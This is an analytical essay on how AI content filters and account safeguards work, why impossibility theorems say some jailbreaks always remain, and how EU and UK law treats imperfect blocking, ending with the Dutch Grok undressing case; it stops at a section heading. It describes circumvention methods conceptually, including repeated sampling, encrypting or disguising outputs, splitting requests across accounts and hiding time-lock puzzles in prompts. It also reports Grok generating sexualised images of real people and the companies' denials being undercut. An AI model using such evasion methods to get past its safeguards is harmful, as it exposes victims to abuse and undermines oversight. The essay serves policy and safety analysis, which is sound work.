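# How robust AI content filters should be when they can always be circumvented

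## How AI content filters work and why some circumvention remains

An AI content filter is software that checks requests to an AI system, or the system's replies, and blocks forbidden content. This typically includes malicious computer code, deepfakes of real people and instructions for making biological weapons, though the rules vary by provider and country. Filters are one kind of safeguard, a term for any measure that keeps an AI system from helping with harmful or unlawful ends. Other safeguards include training a model to refuse requests, checking who holds an account, and monitoring how people use the system over time.

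Some users get round these measures with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI system to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Developers concede that jailbreaks will keep appearing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent filter design from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and says at the outset that no defence is perfectly robust. Since any filter will sometimes fail, a court, regulator or developer judging one needs a view on how much failure is too much. That view depends on how the filters work and where they fail.

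### One request through the system

When someone asks a commercial chatbot for help with producing a restricted chemical, the first check can come before the model starts to answer. A classifier, a model that scores how well a text or image fits a category, scores the prompt. If the score is too high, the system refuses the request without generating an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built an earlier version of such a classifier. The developers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and what to restrict. For instance, it permitted explaining high-school chemistry but restricted help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of both kinds. The developers created more variants through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaking techniques, and trained the classifier on the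 result.

A prompt that passes the filter reaches the model, which is also trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of proper refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its report on safeguards for advanced models that such training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities. A model that refuses a blunt request may still comply when someone rephrases the request or breaks it into steps.

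The next filter checks the answer. Users expect to see text as the model writes it, so a filter that waited for the full answer would either act too late or delay the response. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built therefore estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream once the estimate passes a set limit. The code that stops the stream matters as much as the classifier. One apparently successful attack in their tests resulted from an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

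Checking the prompt and the answer separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two checks with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so they put a lighter one in front. It screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total in one version, to the slower, more accurate classifier. In their final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the numbers the model computes internally while writing. The probe adds almost no compute because the model produces those numbers anyway.

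Providers can also apply safeguards across a user's whole account. They can keep logs, send flagged exchanges to human reviewers, end sessions and, in severe cases, go to the police. Logs let providers find patterns that a real-time check misses, though keeping them somewhat reduces everyone else's privacy. Providers can vary what each account may do, for example by offering verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on pathogens. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which the research organisation GovAI published in August 2026, lists monitoring and access control of this kind among five current practices, along with filtering the training data, post-training, and evaluating the model before release.

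Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering the holes in the next. This works less well when the layers share the same weaknesses. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, independently of one another, only one in a thousand would get through all three. If a single disguise gets past all three, close to one in ten would still get through. The outer layers also exist only where a provider runs them, so someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it with no outside filter.

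### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier gives each request a numerical score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold someone has chosen. Wherever the threshold is set, some harmful requests will score below it (misses) and some harmless ones will score above it (false positives). Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

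Because harmful requests are rare, even a tiny error rate on harmless requests can make a filter block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A threshold that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 will block about 1,000 harmless requests a day, more than ten for each harmful one. If catching 99 of the 100 means flagging one harmless request in 100, the provider stops four more harmful requests a day but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones.

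Developers often choose an acceptable false positive rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and then measured how well the systems resisted attack. With the false positive rate fixed this way, the miss rate depends on the quality of the classifier. Better classifiers can reduce both errors. The team's final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic and resisted attack better than its predecessors. Using two stages also helps, because a flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first threshold can be more sensitive. For any given classifier, though, developers must still trade false positives against misses.

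A filter's miss rate also depends on whose requests are tested. A rate measured on a fixed set of plainly worded harmful requests reflects how the filter handles people who ask once and don't try again. It is a poor guide to how often the filter will fail against people who study it and word their requests to get past it.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific forbidden behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so it effectively turns a guarded model into an unguarded one. Sharma and colleagues define one as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and yields highly detailed and specific harmful information.

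The focus on universal jailbreaks assumes that the attacker is a non-expert trying to carry out a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon. This person cannot check the answers, so they need a technique that works reliably. The process has many steps, so one unlocked answer is of little use, and the general knowledge available in any library is not enough to complete a laboratory procedure. A filter that occasionally leaks a fragment of information may still stop such a person, but a universal jailbreak would get them past it at every step.

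This picture fits weapons better than other harms. A single abusive image of a real person is a complete injury, and a narrow jailbreak is enough to produce it. The word "universal" also has no fixed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues tested attacks on eight target questions and called an attack universal only if it answered all eight in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They classed an attack that managed more than five as a "high-risk vulnerability". A different threshold would have produced a different count of universal attacks from the same tests.

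### Repeated attempts

A low miss rate sounds reassuring until one remembers that the attacker can try again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out the arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts give 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

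| Miss rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

To limit an attacker with a thousand tries to a 1% chance of getting through, the filter could miss no more than about one attempt in 100,000. A thousand tries is not many for a computer program.

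Repeating a request word for word can be enough to get past a model's safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open-weight model, 100 times each at an ordinary setting for randomness. The stricter of two automated judges found at least one unsafe answer for half of the requests. That figure is rough, because some of the answers were incoherent and nobody had checked the judge against human labels. Still, the result shows that a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports a similar rate for more skilled attackers, who could get past safeguards about half of the time with 10 attempts. That figure comes from a discussion of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read.

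Real attempts are not independent, however, partly because requests differ in difficulty, and the formula can err in either direction. Suppose a filter always blocks nine-tenths of forbidden requests and misses the remaining tenth once in every hundred tries. Its average miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, but a thousand tries at a request picked at random now succeed only about 10% of the time. Attackers are almost certain to get an answer to a vulnerable request and never get an answer to any other, a difference that a single published miss rate doesn't show. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) documents a milder form of this in actual models. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts. The average over many requests falls much more slowly, along a power law, because a long tail of requests almost never succeeds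 on a single try. One model without such a tail did not show this slower pattern.

Attackers also learn something from each refusal about what the filter blocks, so the five-hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. A technique that works once may also work for the next request and for other people. For both reasons, the formula is too optimistic about the defender's chances. Account monitoring helps the defender by limiting attempts. A provider that closes an account after twenty flagged prompts prevents the other 980 tries, or at least makes them harder. The number of attempts an attacker can make therefore depends partly on the provider, and two services with the same classifier can offer very different protection.

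### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several papers offer mathematical proofs that no filter, however good, could bring the miss rate to zero. The proofs differ in what they assume and how much they establish.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with filters that judge text by its meaning. Its first result concerns computer code and rests on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as acting as a virus. A filter that must let through harmless code and stop harmful code faces exactly this task. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real machines, but they point to virus detection as a sign that the difficulty is real.

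*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) extends the result to AI agents, with a filter between the agent and the computer it operates. No algorithmic filter in that position can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. The proof rules out achieving both zero misses and zero false positives, but not either one alone, since a filter that blocks every program has no misses. The paper also shows that a finite blacklist cannot block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many of them.

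The second result of Glukhov and colleagues, which covers a filter that sees only the output, does hold for texts of limited length. If the model can apply any reversible transformation, such as encryption, to its answer when asked, and the user can undo the transformation, then any innocent-looking text could stand for a forbidden one under some such transformation. A filter that does not know which transformation the user chose cannot tell whether a text is innocent or disguised. If the filter must treat disguised forbidden content as forbidden, then to be consistent it must either forbid every output or permit every output.

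A measurement by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that actual models satisfy the assumption imperfectly. They ran a difficult science test on Claude Opus 4 under two jailbreaks that disguise requests and answers. The model's score fell from 74.2% without a jailbreak to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that an attacker could find disguises that impair the model less. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof leaves out filters that take prompt and answer together and filters that read the model's internal state. Exchange classifiers and probes are filters of these two kinds, so the strict form of the theorem does not apply to these newer designs.

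The third argument does apply to these filters, because a forbidden output can often be split into permitted pieces. The functions that make up a piece of malicious software may each be ordinary, and a user can request them in separate conversations and then combine them. A filter that judges one conversation at a time would find nothing forbidden. Monitoring whole accounts could in principle reveal the pattern, but the Frontier Model Forum observes that users can also spread the pieces over several accounts. But the attacker has to know what the pieces are and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any text from a model that outputs only single letters, but only if they already had the text. The method is therefore more useful to an expert who wants to save labour than to the novice who worried Sharma's team.

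Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, look at computing power. A filter is normally much cheaper to run than the model it guards; if it were just as powerful, one might as well use the filter in place of the model, and the question of who guards the filter would come up again. Their main theorem turns this gap into a hiding place by means of a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The standard example asks for

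*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can shorten the exponent and finish quickly. Anyone who does not must, as far as cryptographers know, square a number *t* times in sequence, and extra processors do not help. The attacker picks *t* so that the model has time to finish and the filter does not, encrypts a harmful instruction with the answer as the key, and hides the result in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. To a filter that runs much faster than the model, this prompt is indistinguishable from an innocent one.

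The theorem holds for a specially constructed model that looks for such puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds inside. No commercial chatbot has that design, and Ball and colleagues call their model's behaviour contrived. They respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before, and cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. A companion theorem covers output filters, including filters that run for longer than the model, but it also needs a contrived notion of harm, in which whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle buried in it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety and that judgement has to be built into the model. Their argument is a persuasive objection to relying on outside filters alone,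 but it is not evidence that prompts of this kind work on the models people use.

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broadest claim, that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts" (NIST, 2026). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth, and treats an AI system's safeguards as such a set. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final article in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June.

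The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because one can always pad a working one with harmless words. The proof uses the statement that no program of length *n* or less, for some large number *n*, can print a given forbidden prompt. This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, since there are only finitely many short programs and each prints at most one. Suppose a program searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until a checker confirms the statement for some prompt, and then prints that prompt. This program can be much shorter than *n*, so it would print something that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is often true.

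The theorem limits what a checker can prove about a prompt's complexity, but a filter can block a prompt without settling that question. Vassilev argues that because some truths about forbidden prompts are unprovable, some forbidden prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't show that this conclusion follows. For example, a system that refuses every prompt is consistent with the theorem, yet no forbidden prompt evades it. His second version, for prompts of limited length, has the same gap. His conclusion is better supported by the informal argument he gives alongside the proof, that rules are finite, human language is endlessly ambiguous, and people can phrase a harmful intent in more ways than any rule-writer will foresee. This is very likely true of current filters, but the support for it comes from experience with language and very little from the mathematics.

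### Existence and cost

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed theorems of this kind before most of these papers appeared. They found some too specific, or too dependent on unstated assumptions, to apply widely, and concluded that the logical ones rule out guarantees of 100% security. A safeguard can still be useful without that guarantee. Every password-protected account has a string of characters that opens it, but people still use passwords because finding the string takes too long. The theorems about filters likewise show, under their assumptions, that a way around exists, but not that it is easy to find or that the output it produces is useful. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and that adding rules against newly found prompts still makes their work harder.

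The comparison with passwords fails in one important respect. A password's owner can calculate how long a search for it would take. No such calculation exists for a filter, so developers learn its strength only by paying people to try to break it. If those people fail, the filter may be strong, or they may not have been skilled enough. Cunningham and colleagues report that a strong classifier system withstood universal attacks in a bounty programme, but that expert attackers with automated tools later found universal jailbreaks after substantial effort.

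Because some circumvention will remain, Vassilev advises developers to search constantly for new jailbreaks, update the safeguards against each one, and plan for quick recovery when an exploit succeeds. According to NIST, the aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend. But attackers have different budgets, and a bored teenager, a fraud ring and a government would each pay a different amount for the same answer. Each safeguard that makes attacks more expensive also tends to block some harmless requests from ordinary users.

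## The test for website blocking, which accepts some circumvention

European courts dealt with this problem for websites before anyone put it to them about chatbots. Film and music companies wanted internet providers to block pirate sites, and the providers replied that any customer who wanted to could get round a block. Under EU law, a block doesn't have to stop everyone, but it must make access difficult and seriously discourage people from trying, without needlessly cutting them off from lawful material. The leading case is *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives national courts binding interpretations of EU law.

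### The kino.to case

The website kino.to let people stream or download films for free. Two film companies, Constantin Film and Wega, said it offered more than 130,000 films without permission and at times drew over four million users a day. They asked UPC Telekabel, a large Austrian internet provider, to block it. UPC had no dealings with the people behind kino.to and refused, so the companies sued in Vienna.

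In May 2011 the Vienna Commercial Court ordered UPC to block kino.to by two methods. In a DNS block, the provider's servers stop translating a site's name into the numerical address that computers use. In an IP block, the provider stops forwarding requests to that address. The court found that UPC could do both without great expense and that users could very easily get round both, but it knew of no more effective method. Users needed no special technical knowledge, and the operators could always move the site to a new name or address. A month later the site closed after German police acted against its operators. The case continued because Austrian law required the higher courts to decide on the facts as they stood at the time of the first judgment.

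An appeal court then removed the two methods from the order and forbade UPC to give its customers access to the site. Austrian lawyers call this an *Erfolgsverbot*, or outcome prohibition. On its face it imposes a duty of result, which UPC would breach if even one customer reached the site. But if the film companies proved a breach and asked for a penalty, UPC could avoid the penalty by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures.

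UPC appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court. It argued, among other things, that users can circumvent every blocking method and that some methods cost too much. The Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether such an open-ended order was compatible with the fundamental rights that EU law protects.

Pedro Cruz Villalón, the Advocate General who gave the Court a non-binding opinion on the case, thought judges should specify the blocking methods rather than leave the choice to the provider, UPC. Under the order, UPC risked a penalty if it chose a mild block out of regard for its customers, and a dispute with those customers if it chose a severe one. He accepted that judges could specify methods that people could easily circumvent.

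The CJEU accepted the open-ended order. It reasoned that the provider could choose methods that suited its resources, and that it would not have to make "unbearable sacrifices" because it could avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable measures. The Court thought this leniency was justified in particular because the provider had not committed the infringement itself.

### What the Court required of a block

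The approval came with two conditions. The first is that the provider's measures must not unnecessarily deprive users of lawful information. The CJEU said the measures must be "strictly targeted" at the infringement. It had earlier refused to let courts make providers filter all customers' traffic, but this order concerned a single site. An open-ended order lets the provider choose its method outside court, so a judge may never consider how that method affects users. The Court therefore also required national law to let users challenge the block once they know what it is.

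The second condition protects the copyright holders. The measures must prevent access to the films, or at least have the effect of "making it difficult to achieve and of seriously discouraging internet users" from reaching them.

The Court gave three reasons why this wording allows some circumvention. A provider may leave out measures that are achievable but unreasonable, so some infringement will continue. A method that would end infringement completely may not exist, or may not work in practice. And although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, its text does not make that protection absolute. Some remaining piracy therefore does not prove that the provider broke the law. The Court still required measures effective enough to give genuine protection, so a token effort would fail.

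Critics complained that nobody could tell from this test what a provider had to do. Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU in UPC Telekabel Wien*, a legal blog post written within days of the judgment, objects that the Court weakens the requirement from genuine protection to serious discouragement within a single sentence, and never says whether DNS or IP blocking would meet it. A provider learns whether its measures were reasonable only after it has chosen them, when a judge is already considering a penalty. UPC had argued that both methods were disproportionate, but it would have risked a penalty if it had used neither.

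WILMap's *UPC Telekabel Wien GmbH v Constantin Film Verleih GmbH* (2014), a summary in a Stanford database of internet liability law, gives a more favourable reading. It treats the two conditions as the definition of "reasonable", so a measure qualifies if it spares lawful access and at least seriously discourages unlawful access. This helps somewhat, but "seriously discouraging" is still hard to apply, because the Court did not specify what share of users a block must stop or how much time or skill getting around it must take.

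Savola points out in *Proportionality of Website Blocking*, a survey of European case law, that there may be no method that meets both conditions by seriously discouraging users without being too costly, complicated or intrusive. Wolters Kluwer's blogger thinks the judgment hints that courts should then prefer the less intrusive method, even if it is easier to circumvent. That seems a fair reading of the passage on methods that people can circumvent, but the Court did not say so outright.

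### One block, step by step

The Austrian Supreme Court also asked whether a judge may order a specific block that costs a fair amount and that users can easily get round. The CJEU approved the open-ended order and left this question unanswered. Cruz Villalón answered it in his opinion, which shows how a judge would test the DNS and IP blocks on kino.to for proportionality, meaning whether they are suitable, necessary and not excessive in their burden on other rights. Some versions of the test, Savola notes, first ask whether the aim is legitimate, and protecting copyright plainly is.

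The next step is suitability, meaning that the block must contribute to the aim. Cruz Villalón thought that ease of circumvention did not by itself make a block unsuitable. Many users may be able to get round the block, but they won't necessarily all do so, and many others will not know how. Some will learn from the block that the site is illegal and stay away. He wrote that assuming otherwise would mean assuming that every user intends to further a breach of the law. If the operators move the site, users have to search for it again, and repeated blocks make the search harder. So the kino.to block passes this step even though it is easy to evade.

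The judge must next consider necessity, which means choosing the least burdensome measure that would serve the aim. Besides the two blocks, UPC could have sent all its customers' traffic through a proxy server and filtered it there. A proxy is much more complex and burdens the provider more, and users can get round it too. If the simpler blocks are comparably effective, the judge should not require the proxy.

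Blocking an IP address blocks every site that shares it. Nobody had established that kino.to shared its address with harmless sites, but evidence about shared addresses can be wrong. Savola describes an English order against FirstRow, a sports streaming site, which the court granted on evidence that the site had an address to itself. That evidence later appeared to be incorrect, and the order led to substantial over-blocking.

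The last step weighs the burden of a block against its benefit. Cruz Villalón listed four factors: the block's expected success, complexity, cost and duration. He told judges to consider that one order may be the first of many, and suggested that copyright holders might pay some or all of the cost if the total grew too large. Copyright holders should also pursue the site's operators first where they can. Savola reports that Finland's three largest providers each spent about 10,000 euros on blocking The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, and about 100,000 euros on lawyers, and that the Finnish courts found this proportionate.

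The kino.to block would probably pass this test because it was cheap, the infringement was enormous, and none of the parties defended the site's content as lawful. Cruz Villalón left the decision on any actual block to the national court, but concluded that, in general, neither considerable cost nor easy circumvention makes a block disproportionate by itself.

National judges have disagreed most about how well a block must be expected to work. In England, Mr Justice Arnold ordered the provider BT to block the piracy site Newzbin2 and said the order would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of users. In January 2014, two months before the CJEU's judgment, a Dutch appeal court lifted a block on The Pirate Bay after research suggested that most of the affected users got around it or used another site. The case was being appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court when Savola wrote.

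Savola attributes disagreements of this kind to judges' different views of a block's purpose. A block meant to make a point or educate the public can succeed even if people can get around it, whereas one meant to reduce piracy may need measurable results. The phrase "seriously discouraging" falls somewhere between the two, which may be why courts on both sides can accept it.

### Search results and geo-blocks

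The test soon spread beyond copyright. Under EU data protection law, people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. In 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to apply such removals to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed the links only from its versions for EU countries. It later offered to also hide them from anyone searching from the person's home country, whichever version they used. The CNIL found this insufficient and fined the company 100,000 euros.

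In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law did not currently require Google to remove links worldwide, though it did not forbid national authorities to order this after weighing the rights involved. Google did have to remove the links from its versions for all member states. Where necessary, it also had to add measures preventing people searching from within the EU from reaching the links or, "at the very least, seriously discouraging" them. The Court took these words by analogy from the kino.to judgment, and left the French court to decide whether Google's new system, which sorted users by their apparent location, was good enough. So Google may have met its duty even if a person in Lyon can still find the links by taking some trouble to search as if from abroad. The case also extended the test from UPC, which merely carried other people's data, to a company that compiles its own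 lists of results.

The most recent case concerns the diary of Anne Frank. Parts of her manuscripts are under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037, but the copyright has expired in Belgium and many other countries. In 2021 a group of Dutch and Belgian institutions put a scholarly edition online for free. They added a geo-block, which uses IP addresses to turn away visitors who appear to be in a country where the copyright survives. A Dutch reader can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from somewhere else. The Anne Frank Fonds, which owns the copyright, sued and lost twice in the Dutch courts before the Dutch Supreme Court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

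The CJEU's *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (9 July 2026) went against the Fonds on the main point. Someone who publishes such a work must use an "effective" technological measure to keep out readers from the country where it is protected. A geo-block is effective if it is "state of the art". It need not be absolute, and the fact that a VPN can defeat it is not decisive in itself. The case then returned to the Dutch Supreme Court, which has to decide whether this geo-block meets that standard.

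The Court's comparison of three ways of restricting access makes the standard clearer than the phrase "state of the art" does. The geo-block was acceptable if it was up to date. A password login would have protected the Fonds better, but the Court did not require one because it would have deprived the public in countries such as Belgium of free access to a work that is free there. The website also asked visitors to click a button confirming that they were in a permitted country, but the Court considered this ineffective because it depended entirely on their honesty.

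The CJEU also ruled that if the geo-block is ineffective, the publisher is responsible for the infringement and the VPN provider is not. The Dutch court had asked whether it matters how many people are willing and able to use a VPN. The CJEU said that the possibilities of circumvention are part of the assessment but, as in kino.to, it set no numerical threshold.

### Which circumvention counts: age checks in Britain

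Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has gone further in saying which evasions a service must deal with. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a service that publishes pornography must check ages so that children are "not normally able" to encounter it, and the checks must be "highly effective". Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) sets four criteria for these checks: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Technical accuracy is how well a method tells children from adults under laboratory conditions. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* defines robustness as how well the method works in actual use, where people may try to fool it.

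The rule on circumvention requires a service to act against a technique if children can easily get hold of it and it is reasonable to assume that they may use it. The rule would cover a trick that any fourteen-year-old can copy from a video, but presumably not an elaborate forgery that only a specialist could produce. Ofcom also tells services not to host or permit content that directs or encourages children to get round the checks.

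This is more definite than "seriously discouraging", because it ties the duty to particular people and the means available to them. It still doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. SCL's legal news report *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online* says that Ofcom decided against numerical thresholds such as 99% accuracy for now, but may add them once testing methods mature. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counts over 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. It says that circumvention "appears low", but cautions that reporting bias may hide some of it.

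Ofcom's guidance suggests four measures for providers of generative AI tools that are not meant for pornography but can produce it: keyword blockers, classifiers that stop the output, removal of pornography from the training data, and red teaming, in which authorised people attack the system to measure its defences.

### The case for using the same test on AI filters

The best argument for applying the website-blocking test to AI filters is that the alternatives are worse. No filter stops every jailbreak, so a rule requiring complete prevention would put every provider in breach immediately, or push them to refuse so much that ordinary users lost much of the benefit. The CJEU rejected a rule of this kind for geo-blocks. It reasoned that if every block a VPN can defeat were treated as ineffective, people in countries where the diary is out of copyright would lose much of their access to it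 because of copyright in other countries.

Cruz Villalón's point about users may also apply to AI filters. Many people who ask a chatbot for something forbidden are probably curious or impulsive, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. If so, a filter can prevent a good deal of misuse even if every expert can get around it.

The reasoning isn't specific to websites either, because it rests on the idea that no right is absolute and that protecting one person's right burdens other people. An opponent can reply that UPC got lenient treatment partly because it had not committed the infringement, whereas an AI provider's own model writes the forbidden text. But the institutions in the Anne Frank case had put the manuscripts online themselves, and the Court still allowed them to rely on an imperfect block. This is only a partial answer, because those institutions were serving readers who had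 every right to the text, and a sexual deepfake of a real person has no such readers. AI providers need to protect access for people who make harmless requests, and those people lose out only when the filter mistakes their requests for forbidden ones.

If this test applied to an AI provider, the provider would choose its own safeguards but would have to be able to justify them to a judge afterwards. It would therefore need records of what it tested, which alternatives it considered and what they would have cost.

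Some safeguards would clearly fail the test. A box where users confirm that they are medical researchers is no better than the button on the Anne Frank website. A model that refuses a request but complies when the user sends it again does not seriously discourage anybody. The "state of the art" would also rise over time. Once some developers run classifiers that read prompt and answer together at little extra cost, another large provider could hardly defend using a list of banned words. A small provider might be allowed weaker safeguards, since the CJEU takes account of the cost and practicality of the available measures.

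Ofcom's two-part rule would help to decide which jailbreaks the provider has to deal with. The provider would have to act against a jailbreak that circulates publicly and that ordinary users can copy, but it would not be at fault merely because a skilled team found a new one after weeks of work. The first kino.to condition would also oblige the provider to keep the filter narrow, measure how many harmless requests it blocks, and give people a way to contest a refusal. Providing a way to contest refusals is harder than it is for website blocks, which are the same for everyone.

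The test works least well when a few successful users can do most of the damage. In piracy, each viewer who gives up reduces the loss a little, and the few who persist cost the film companies little more than the price of their own tickets. With biological weapons, most of the danger comes from the few who persist, so a filter that discourages everyone else does very little to reduce it. A judge can take account of this through proportionality, because a graver harm justifies heavier measures and more wrongful blocking. But the judge then has to estimate how much harm the remaining users could do, and the "seriously discouraging" standard includes no way to do that.

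## Legal duties to prevent the output itself

Groups that represent victims of sexual deepfakes want a stricter rule than the one for website blocking. In their view, a provider must prevent its own system from making the forbidden images and bear the consequences if it fails. In March 2026 a Dutch judge took much the same view in a case about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A few months later the EU banned AI systems that make such images, but the wording of the ban leaves more room for safeguards that sometimes fail.

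### The Grok case

According to the Amsterdam District Court (2026) in *Offlimits v X.AI*, Musk announced around 29 December 2025 that users of his social network X could edit images there with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. xAI says it strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of minors on 4 January and restricted revealing images of real people by 20 January. X announced its own technical measures on 14 January. Two days later, *The Guardian* reported that it could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis.

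Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February demanding that they stop. It received no reply and sued later that month, with support from a victims' fund. The European Commission had already opened an investigation into X, but Offlimits thought regulators were moving too slowly, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*.

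The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March and "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The two sides met on 9 March, and Offlimits said its own tests showed otherwise. The lawyers asked for the accounts, prompts and results so that their clients could investigate. After the meeting, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video. Grok did not check whether the person had agreed. Offlimits sent the companies examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

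The judge gave this demonstration a lot of weight and said the lawyers' denial and the video dated from the same day. According to the judgment's statement of facts, the letter containing the denial was dated three days earlier, but the video undermines the denial either way.

### How the judge answered the impossibility defence

The companies said that their new safeguards made it impossible to generate child abuse material with Grok. This was hard to reconcile with their statement that "a 100% compliance guarantee is technically impossible". Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) quotes their lawyers as saying that some users will always get round security measures.

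The judge replied that the first claim "is inconsistent with" the second. The judge found reasonable doubt about whether the companies had shown that their safeguards worked, and did not rule on whether complete prevention is technically possible. The January measures apparently did not cover Grok's standalone app. Offlimits had also produced images of a girl it described as about 14. The judge could not establish a fictional person's age and left the legal status of those images open, but took them as a sign that users could still push at the limits.

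The companies said they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and Grok had refused. The judge considered this insufficient, partly because the companies admitted they had never tested prompts that mentioned a minor's age. They said such tests were illegal. The judge thought the lack of testing was hard to reconcile with their certainty that the safeguards could not fail.

xAI also argued that the user makes the image and Grok is only a tool. The judge answered that a court can order a company to prevent unlawful images without first deciding whether the company is liable for them. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the appropriate party to prevent them. The judge called xAI an "internet intermediary", the kind of company to which the CJEU had shown some leniency in *UPC Telekabel Wien*, but the order contains no similar leniency.

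The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute sexual images using the function that partly or wholly undresses people, if those people live in the Netherlands and have not expressly consented. It also forbids xAI to make or distribute, in the Netherlands, images that Dutch law classes as child pornography. xAI must explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI is in breach, although for X's American company this applies only to the undressing images. xAI and the two X companies each owe €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which they break their part of the order, up to €10 million per company.

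Metro reports that the judge refused a worldwide ban. But Offlimits (2026) says xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere, because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. This seems right in practice unless xAI can make its safeguards reliable for everyone, since the order would cover an image that a user in Brazil makes from a photograph of someone from Utrecht.

This was an interim ruling, based on what the judge found plausible after a short hearing, so a later court could decide differently. Offlimits' director, Robbert Hoving, was "100 percent" sure that xAI would appeal, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits*. There appear to be no public reports of an appeal or penalty payment, though either could have gone unreported.

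### What the EU ban prohibits

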